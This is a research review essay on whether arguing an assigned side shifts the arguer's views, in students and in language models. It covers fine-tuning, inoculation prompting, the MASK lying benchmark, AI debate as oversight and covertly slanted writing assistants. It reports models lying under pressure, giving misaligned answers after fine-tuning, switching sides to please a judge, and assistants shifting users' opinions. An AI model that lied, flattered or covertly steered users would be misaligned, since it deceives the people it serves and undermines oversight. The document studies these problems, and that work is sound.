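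Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it inoculates against that trait. If the prompt brings out more of the trait than the training rewards, training can even reduce the trait. A model whose essays are more one-sided than its training examples might therefore learn to be more moderate from them.

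The persona a prompt evokes may also matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under 15 system prompts. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its usual one, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt that casts the model as a debater might likewise keep what the model learns from spreading to other prompts, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

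### Where the comparison with people fails

These findings resemble the old idea that people change their attitudes less when they have an outside reason for what they wrote. Betley and colleagues' explanation, that insecure code written on request reveals little about the assistant's character, is close to Bem's self-perception theory.

But the human side of the comparison is itself in doubt, since the offer of a choice made no difference in the 39-laboratory replication.

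The instruction can also work without excusing the behaviour. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" makes insecure code look worse, but it still limits the spread of bad behaviour because it makes the code predictable. In Festinger's theory, by contrast, a reason helps only if it justifies the act.

The cue can also bring the behaviour back, even when it is negated. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but they often did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that models often still gave misaligned answers when the cue was negated.

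Authorship also seems to have the opposite effect in models from the one it has in people. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns from text that someone else wrote, so it has no act of its own to justify. Dubiński and colleagues compared this with training a model on its own text. In both cases, the text consisted of wrong answers to trivia questions, written under an instruction to answer wrongly. When they repeated the instruction after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. If models persuaded themselves by writing, their own text should have changed them more. Text from another model is more surprising, which fits Tan and colleagues' account. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar benefit from training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not.

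### One side or both, with or without the assignment

The table applies these findings to essays about public policy. Only the upper left cell rests on measured changes in political opinion.

| Training essays | Assignment missing from the data | Assignment visible in the data |
|---|---|---|
| One side only | The model moves towards that side, perhaps on other subjects too. Graham and colleagues measured this with economics answers. | The model changes little in ordinary conversations, and more when a prompt resembles the assignment. This is inferred from the work on code and inoculation. |
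| Both sides equally | The model moves towards an even split, whatever it thought before. This is inferred. | The model argues either side better and its opinions change little. This is inferred. |

The even split follows from the loss function. If half of the unlabelled essays favour a policy, the loss is lowest when the model favours it half the time. With enough training, a model that supported the policy in 90% of its answers would drop towards 50%, even if it had good reasons for its support. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that after training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%.

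They then added the instruction to speak Spanish to the Spanish half only, and the model learned to answer in French. This suggests a risk for developers who label essays inconsistently. If only the essays for an unpopular position were labelled as assigned, the model might adopt the popular position as its own view, even if it trained on equal numbers of essays for each side.

The wording of the request could also matter for reasons unrelated to dissonance. If the prompt is "You can choose either side" and every training essay is in favour, the model has to learn which side to pick, so training would teach it a preference. It doesn't have to learn this when the prompt is "You must write in favour", because the side is already specified. A later test might therefore show more attitude change after free choice, as Festinger's theory predicts.

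Real training sets contain much besides essays, which could cause the usual tests to miss a shift in the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt made the questions look like coding tasks, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

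A direct test would therefore need to do more than ask for opinions in a fresh context. Researchers could train four copies of a model on the same essays, one for each cell of the table, and a fifth on neutral text. They would then ask each copy about policies both in and outside the essays, first with no system prompt and then with one that resembles the assignment. They would need to vary the wording, because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found in 2,693 test results that the effects of fine-tuning and prompting depend on each other.

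Researchers would also need to test more than one starting model. Anthropic reports that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which description of intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. If that description said that the model argues assigned sides on request, training on the essays might change its views less than it otherwise would.

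## Whether a view formed by one's own advocacy is honestly held

A model that had learned from unlabelled essays to support higher fees might do so in every conversation and never state a view that contradicts its answers. Similarly, people who have argued themselves into a position mean what they now say. They are not lying, but they may have formed the belief carelessly.

### Sincerity and accuracy

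In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes two virtues of truth. Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes, and accuracy is the disposition to take care that what one believes is true. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Williams wanted to explain why truth is valuable and offered no theory of what it is.

Someone who studies the university's accounts closely and then lies about them is accurate but insincere. The student who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees and now supports them may have the opposite fault. She is sincere when she tells a friend that fees should rise, so Richard Murphy's complaint in 1957, that debaters say publicly what they do not believe, no longer applies to her. But if she holds the view only because she happened to argue for it, and has never checked it, she has failed in accuracy. This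 is true even if fees should rise, because she would be right only by luck.

She did nothing wrong by writing a one-sided essay, since the committee had asked for one. But she makes a mistake if she later treats five minutes of advocacy as an inquiry.

### A cause that is not a reason

Suppose she found eight arguments for the fee rise and never looked for any against it. The committee asked her to argue for the rise because it was short of arguments on that side, which is no evidence that fees should rise. If it had been short of arguments against the rise, she would probably have found eight of those instead.

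A good answer to "Why do you believe that?" often gives a cause of the belief that is also a reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of thinking a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers its name is Owen. "Because the committee gave me that side" may correctly explain why the student holds an opinion, but it gives no reason to think the opinion is true.

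Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. Her main example is G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who chose Oxford over Harvard as a graduate student. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Their Harvard counterparts tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

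Such influences are so common that if they always made a belief unreasonable, hardly anyone could reasonably hold an opinion. Ronald Dworkin held that a person with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that his upbringing led him to it. Vavova objects that this would allow people to ignore even very strong evidence of error. For example, someone who learns that she was hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that it is.

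Vavova imagines an experiment to find out when an influence matters. A volunteer watches a video, reads data on pet therapy for elderly patients and leaves convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell her that half of the videos contained hidden cues that led viewers to read the data that way, and that they cannot say whether hers did. She cannot reassure herself by remembering how convincing the data looked, because the data would also have looked convincing if her video had contained the cues.

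Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it, so the student has to set aside her eight arguments and consider what else she knows. She knows that she searched on only one side, and that even experienced debaters drift towards sides they were assigned at random. These are good reasons for doubt, but unlike the volunteer, she knows which way the influence pushed her, so she can try to correct for it.

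White feared that this kind of argument leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show that their reasoning is reliable without using it. Vavova's principle avoids this by requiring people to revise a belief only when they have positive evidence of error. White also suspected that irrelevant influences are troubling only because they reveal disagreement among equally sensible people. Vavova replies that people brainwashed by a dictator would have reason to doubt their beliefs even if nobody disagreed with them.

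How much the student should revise depends on how strong the influence usually is. In the 39-laboratory replication, writing for the policy raised ratings by about half a point on a 9-point scale. If none of that change came from good reasons, a student who knew only the average should take about half a point off her new rating, but she would not have to give up her opinion altogether. A student whose rating had gone from 2 to 8 would have more reason to doubt her new rating.

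### Real reasons from a one-sided search

She may also have learned something by writing the essay. If she found out that the chemistry laboratories have had no new equipment for fifteen years, that is a reason to raise money, even if someone else told her to look for it.

Kelly defends this kind of discovery in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). He starts from experiments in which people who disagreed about the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and then disagreed even more. They had examined the studies that challenged their views more closely than the ones that supported them, and many of the flaws they found were real.

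Kelly illustrates the point with two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato, who is sure that humans have no immortal soul and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one, Cebes decides that the argument must be faulty because its conclusion is false. In the other, the same conviction makes him study the argument until he finds that a word changes meaning halfway through. The second Cebes has a good reason to reject the argument. His conviction explains only why he looked so hard, and the flaw would be an equally good reason if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

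In the same way, the student's assignment explains why she looked for arguments for the fee rise, but does not make any of them worse. She may still be too confident in how strongly they support the rise when taken together. Kelly points out that how well evidence supports an explanation depends on which alternatives a person knows about. Suppose one of her arguments is that another university raised its fees and its exam results improved. An opponent would have looked for a different explanation, such as stricter admissions. Since she never looked for one, the example seems stronger to her than it should.

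An invented calculation gives an idea of the possible error. Before writing, she thinks it 20% likely that the fee rise is a good idea, which is odds of 1 to 4. She regards each argument as 1.5 times as likely to exist if the fee rise is a good idea as if it is a bad one, and treats the eight as independent evidence. But she set out to find arguments in favour, and a capable student can do that for many bad policies. Suppose that she would find eight for 90% of good policies and 60% of bad ones. Her success then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, only once:

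$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 1.5^{8}\approx 6.4 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.6}\approx 0.38.$$

The first result is a confidence of about 87%, and the second is about 27%. The lower figure is based only on the number of arguments, so one unusually strong argument could justify more confidence. Even so, she would probably learn more by searching equally hard for arguments against the fee rise than by finding a ninth argument for it.

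Kelly thinks people can reasonably believe what one-sided evidence supports if they have no idea it is one-sided. He imagines hearing about a man called Leopold only from someone who passes on the bad and withholds the good. A listener who does not know this can reasonably think badly of Leopold, but should reconsider after learning that the good was withheld. The student knew her evidence was one-sided, because she selected it herself and knew which side she was leaving out. On Kelly's account, she can keep her eight arguments but should be less confident in her conclusion.

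### When rationalisation is useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalisation as inventing beliefs and desires that would have made a past action sensible, and then often adopting them. He argues that this is useful on average because actions can contain information that the person has never put into words.

One of his examples is a woman who instinctively recoils from a snake and concludes that snakes are dangerous. She is wrong about her motive, since she had no such belief when she recoiled, but she now has a useful belief about snakes. Another example comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant women to eat certain seafood species, most of which are toxic. A woman who follows the taboo out of custom, and then explains her behaviour by supposing that the food is harmful, can work out that she should not feed it to her baby either.

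Cushman's argument depends on where the action came from. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped instincts, habits and norms, so these often lead people to act sensibly. Cushman accepts that rationalising a plain mistake would only spread it. The student wrote her essay because somebody asked politely, and she argued for higher fees because the committee needed that side. Her compliance may reflect a sound norm about helping people, but nothing that led her to comply had tested whether fees should rise.

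Cushman's defence would apply better if she had picked the side herself, because years of paying fees might have given her a hunch that guided the choice. Participants in dissonance experiments seldom have a real enough choice for a hunch to guide it.

A useful belief may be false. Thomas and Sarnecka, in a reply to Cushman, argue that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. Cushman mentions the theory that people deceive others better if they convince themselves first. If believing in the fee rise makes the student a better advocate for it, her side benefits, but she has no more reason to think the rise is right.

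### Essays and direct answers

Applying these ideas to a language model requires knowing which of its statements are sincere assertions, meaning statements offered as what the speaker believes. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions and does not treat persuasive writing or arguing a side as lying. By default, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to mislead users, but they let users explicitly set this aside, for example by asking for role-play.

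Under such rules, GPT-4o did not lie when it wrote essays for and against Putin, because the researchers had requested them and knew why they were one-sided. That reason does not apply to the ratings that followed, because Lehr and colleagues asked directly for the model's "true perceptions".

### How the MASK benchmark identifies a lie

Whether a direct answer is sincere depends on what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for this. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that somebody accept it as true. It treats a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing pressures the model to deceive and it answers related questions consistently.

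Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a motive to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separately, they ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. Another language model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares *S* with *B*. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record "no belief". They do not count these cases or evasive replies as lies.

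By this measure, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question about its statements, designed to remove the pressure. Where the benchmark had classed a statement as clearly honest or dishonest, GPT-4o's own account matched that classification 83.6% of the time.

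The benchmark is stricter than the developers' rules about text written on request. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt, including one in which the user simply asks for disinformation. The user knows the text is false, but later readers may not.

Ren and colleagues use "honesty" in a sense close to Williams's "sincerity". Their "accuracy" means only that a belief is true, whereas his means taking care to get it right. Neither of their measures would reveal that a model had got an opinion from assigned essays. A model fine-tuned on essays for higher fees might also favour higher fees when asked neutrally. Its other answers would then match its belief, and it would count as honest.

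### Three readings of a shifted rating

The difficult case is a shift within one conversation. On a 7-point scale, GPT-4o rated Putin's impact on Russia at 2.84 on average after writing about statistics as instructed, and at 3.82 after being told to praise him.

| What counts as the belief | How to describe the rating of 3.82 |
|---|---|
| The neutral answer, 2.84 | The model misreported its belief, which is a lie if it meant to mislead |
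| The latest answer, 3.82 | The model changed its belief and reported it honestly |
| Neither answer | The model had no belief of this precision to report or misreport |

Taking the neutral answer as the belief follows Ren and colleagues' definition. It is also the answer that users would normally get without the essay. The model wrote the essay from what its weights already contained, so the essay gave it little reason to revise that answer. But a lie requires intent as well as a difference between *S* and *B*. Every example in the benchmark gives the model a motive to deceive, whereas the Putin prompts supplied no obvious one. A wish to please the user is a possible motive, but it does not fit the smaller shift after the insistent order.

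One reason to treat the latest answer as honestly held is that people and models should respond to what they read. If a user pastes in the university's accounts and the model then supports a fee rise it had opposed, it is not being dishonest. Ren and colleagues accept that text can have this effect, and they avoid prompts that present new evidence or "a well-researched thesis" because these might update the model's belief. They also leave out matters of opinion, so their selection rules would exclude the Putin conversations for both reasons.

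If the latest answer always counted as the belief, no model could lie, so there must be some sign that the new view extends beyond a single reply. Researchers could repeat the benchmark's consistency checks after the essay, using several neutral questions and some indirect ones, such as a forecast that depends on how competent Putin is. In the GPT-4o study, all four average ratings rose after the model wrote the praise it was told to write, but the increases ranged from 0.08 to 0.98 points. This is weak support for a changed belief, because a favourable tone carried over from the essay could produce the same pattern.

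One can also argue that the model had no belief here. Under the benchmark's rules, inconsistent answers count as "no belief", and models' opinions are often inconsistent, as Wang and Koch found when they reworded moral dilemmas. Larger models pass the benchmark's consistency checks more often, but those checks are about facts rather than opinions.

This reading seems right about the exact number but less convincing about the broader judgement. Both 2.84 and 3.82 are below the neutral midpoint of 4, so on average GPT-4o still rated Putin's impact on Russia as negative after being told to praise him. It could have had a stable belief that his impact was negative without a stable belief about how negative, as many people do. But when the prompt offered a choice of essay, the average after praise was 4.37, which is above the midpoint, so the broader judgement was not stable in that case.

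The reading that the rating is a lie has the least support, because the study offers no evidence of intent. But on any of the three readings, the number depends partly on which essay somebody asked for, so anyone who relies on it has the same reason for caution as the student's friend. The student can only try to ignore her eight arguments when she checks her opinion, whereas a researcher can delete a model's essay and ask again in a fresh context. That comes close to the independent check that Vavova's principle calls for, though it also removes any good argument the model found while writing.

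## Using models as debaters and essay writers

A student-union officer might ask an assistant for a speech in favour of higher fees and then, in the same conversation, ask whether it thinks fees should rise. She will probably treat the answer as a second opinion, but the model generates it from a context that includes the speech. After GPT-4o had praised Putin as instructed, it rated him 0.59 points higher on average on a 7-point scale. A shift of that size hardly matters if the model was already firmly for or against higher fees, but it may settle the answer if the model was nearly undecided. The officer can't tell which case applies because she never saw what the model would have said without the speech.

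### A debater before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point she can assess, so she doesn't need to know everything about both places.

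The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the model that answered Bali comes to state, when asked, that Bali really is the better choice, this makes little difference to the verdict. The judge still needs the best case for each answer, and the opponent can still find the passport problem.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, raise the concern that a debater convinced of a wrong answer isn't lying, so it might argue as well as its opponent. Debate relies mainly on the opponent, who can expose a false statement whether or not the speaker believes it, so the concern is less serious than it would be if the method relied on liars giving themselves away.

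A convinced debater could still do harm by refusing to resign. In the 2018 proposal, a debate ends when one model resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that models are poor at estimating their chances of winning. They ran three-round debates on six policy motions with ten models, and privately asked each model after every speech how likely it was to win.

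| Opponent | Average estimate after the opening speech | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, with the chance of winning given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more. Each time the models gave an estimate, they had seen one more of their own speeches than of their opponent's. This may explain why the first estimates were high, but it explains the later rise less well, because the relative imbalance shrank from one speech against none to three against two.

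These estimates are about winning, and a lawyer can expect to win a case she thinks is unjust. They resemble human debaters' confidence in their assigned side, which is a different measure from their attitude to the motion.

A debater's stated view matters more when somebody later asks for its frank opinion, because arguing may have changed that opinion. Irving and colleagues largely avoid this problem by letting their debaters choose their own answers at the start. After training, a user can take that first answer and skip the debate. Training might have changed the answer, but the debater gives it before arguing for it in that conversation. In many later experiments, the researchers assign the sides, so a debater's opening answer doesn't show its view.

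### Arguing with and against prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues recorded four models' views before any debate. They asked 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. When they let a model choose a side and described a judge who was likely to disagree with it, the model often switched to the judge's side. It rarely switched without a description of the judge. The side a model picks to win a debate is therefore a poor guide to its opinion.

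The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of each question in turn, and a separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters won more often when they argued for the view they had stated earlier.

This advantage may have little to do with belief. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and on average chose the same side in 84.5% of them, whichever models were arguing. Some questions were also lopsided, such as whether a court judge should accept a bribe. On such a question, the debater and the judge probably share the view that is easier to defend, so a model arguing against its own view was also arguing against the judge's.

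The quality of the arguments supports this reading. A GPT-5 model compared the same debater's arguments for and against its own view, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If models argued better for their own views, the arguments for the debater's view should have received the higher ratings.

The researchers measured views only before the debates, so the study doesn't show whether arguing changed those views. They could have tested this by asking the same questions afterwards, with the debate still in the context window.

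A later study suggests that judges can benefit even when a debater argues against its own view. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological subject while another copy defended a false one. If the model had a view on which statement was true, one copy was arguing against it. People chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, up from 41.3% before. When a single copy argued for one assigned statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

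Models benefited less reliably as judges. When the researchers gave them no prior belief to adopt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### An agent that drafts and then decides

An agent that writes advocacy may later have to act on the same subject. Suppose a university's assistant drafts the case for higher fees on Monday, and on Thursday it ranks proposals for closing the budget gap. The draft could influence the ranking if it is still in context, or if the assistant has saved a note such as "higher fees are the strongest option". Nobody asks the assistant for its opinion on Thursday, so a shift would be harder to notice than in the officer's conversation.

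The evidence for this risk is indirect. Geng and colleagues found that models often acted differently after a debate, but those models had been defending their own answers. Dabas and colleagues found that irrelevant memories of a user's habits could spoil an agent's work, but those memories did not come from essays. Neither experiment shows how much an assigned draft would affect a later decision.

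### How well the remedies work

The surest remedy is to ask for the opinion in a fresh context. This doesn't need testing, because the essay can't affect the answer there unless a memory feature or a summary carries its conclusion over. For the university's assistant, this would mean assigning the ranking to an agent that has neither the draft nor the notes about it.

Asking for the model's opinion before it writes the essay is just as safe, since the essay can't affect that answer. But the answer stays in the model's context if the same conversation continues, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 changed its first answer much less often when that answer was visible. Asking early might therefore make a later answer more stable, or the model might simply repeat itself. The GPT-4o experiments collected ratings only after the essay, so they did not test this.

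When a separate instance judges the debate, it doesn't see the speeches labelled as its own. Wang and Koch's results with planted answers suggest that this would have mattered a great deal for GPT-4o and much less for newer models. The arguments can still influence a separate judge, since Cummins and colleagues found that an essay moved ratings regardless of who had written it. The judge should therefore read both cases. Both studies by Carro and colleagues used separate judges throughout, so they don't show how much separation helps.

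Writing both sides might cancel the effect of content, but the order could matter. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, when debaters spoke one after the other, the judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. A model that writes for a policy and then against it might also lean towards the side it argued last. A user could run the task in both orders and compare the answers. The experiments on GPT-4o's essays did not test this remedy either.

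Telling a model that its side was assigned may not do much to reduce the shift. When Lehr and colleagues ordered GPT-4o to write an essay, the model could see the order in the conversation, yet most of the shift remained. A more explicit statement may do better. In their pilots on Xi Jinping, writing an assigned hostile essay lowered the model's rating of him only half as much when the model also had to acknowledge that it had not chosen the essay. But these were small, separate pilots, so something else may have caused the difference.

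Telling the model to disregard the essay is the easiest remedy and a weak one, since GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted despite that instruction.

### People who write with AI

A writing assistant can also lead people to argue for something they would not otherwise have said. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. The researchers had set the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, without telling the writers.

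The suggestions shifted the posts by about half a standard deviation in the model's direction. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on survey opinions was *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Both effects are slightly smaller than that of the tuition essay in the 39-laboratory replication, but nobody had assigned these writers a side. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced.

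Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote about standardised testing with a slanted assistant ended nearly half a point closer to its position on a 5-point scale than people who wrote alone. The second experiment, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, measured opinions weeks beforehand. People who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

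Warnings about the slant made no difference, whether they came before or after the writing. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Warnings did work in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where stressing an AI's risk of error, rather than its accuracy, made people less likely to follow its wrong medical recommendations and to pick up its biases. Unlike a wrong recommendation, a one-sided argument about the death penalty may contain no error to catch. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Similarly, a user can ask a model for its opinion before asking it to write the essay.

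### Whether borrowed text persuades the writer

If an assistant gives the officer a finished paragraph and it convinces her, this is ordinary persuasion. It becomes self-persuasion when making the argument herself adds to the effect of reading it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues partly tested this by giving one group a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before they wrote. The list had less effect than the live suggestions, so reading the arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. But the live suggestions arrived while people were pausing to think, and may have got more attention than the list.

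In the 2023 experiment, writers with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% whole from the model. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 of those sessions and interviewed 19 other people as they watched replays of their own writing. The suggestions interrupted people's search for ideas and gave them topics, which they then developed in their own words. One man had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

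This looks like biased scanning in which the assistant does part of the search. Biased scanning could also explain why opinions shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first 2026 experiment who accepted none of the suggested text, since they may still have taken up its topics. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control, so they also met the condition of perceived choice. Dissonance or self-perception could therefore contribute. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

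Talking to a model can affect people even when the model takes no side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 people write advice on personal dilemmas, either after talking to a model that was told not to recommend anything or after reading fixed AI-generated text. The conversations made people give more weight to personal interests relative to social ones (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51), but the difference had almost disappeared by the next task. A larger effect from live suggestions than from a fixed list is therefore not enough by itself to establish self-persuasion.

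An assistant that nobody has deliberately slanted can also change what an essay argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 100 people in which relying heavily on a model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in the number of neutral essays on whether money leads to happiness. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question from the start. The result also describes only the essays, and the writers may still have held firmer opinions than they expressed.

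The replays that Bhat and colleagues used in their interviews could help separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading suggestions. One person would write with a slanted assistant, and another would watch the replay, seeing the same suggestions at the same moments without writing. If the writer's opinion moved further than the viewer's, writing would have had an effect beyond that of reading. Janis and King found that speakers' opinions moved further than listeners' on two of their three topics.
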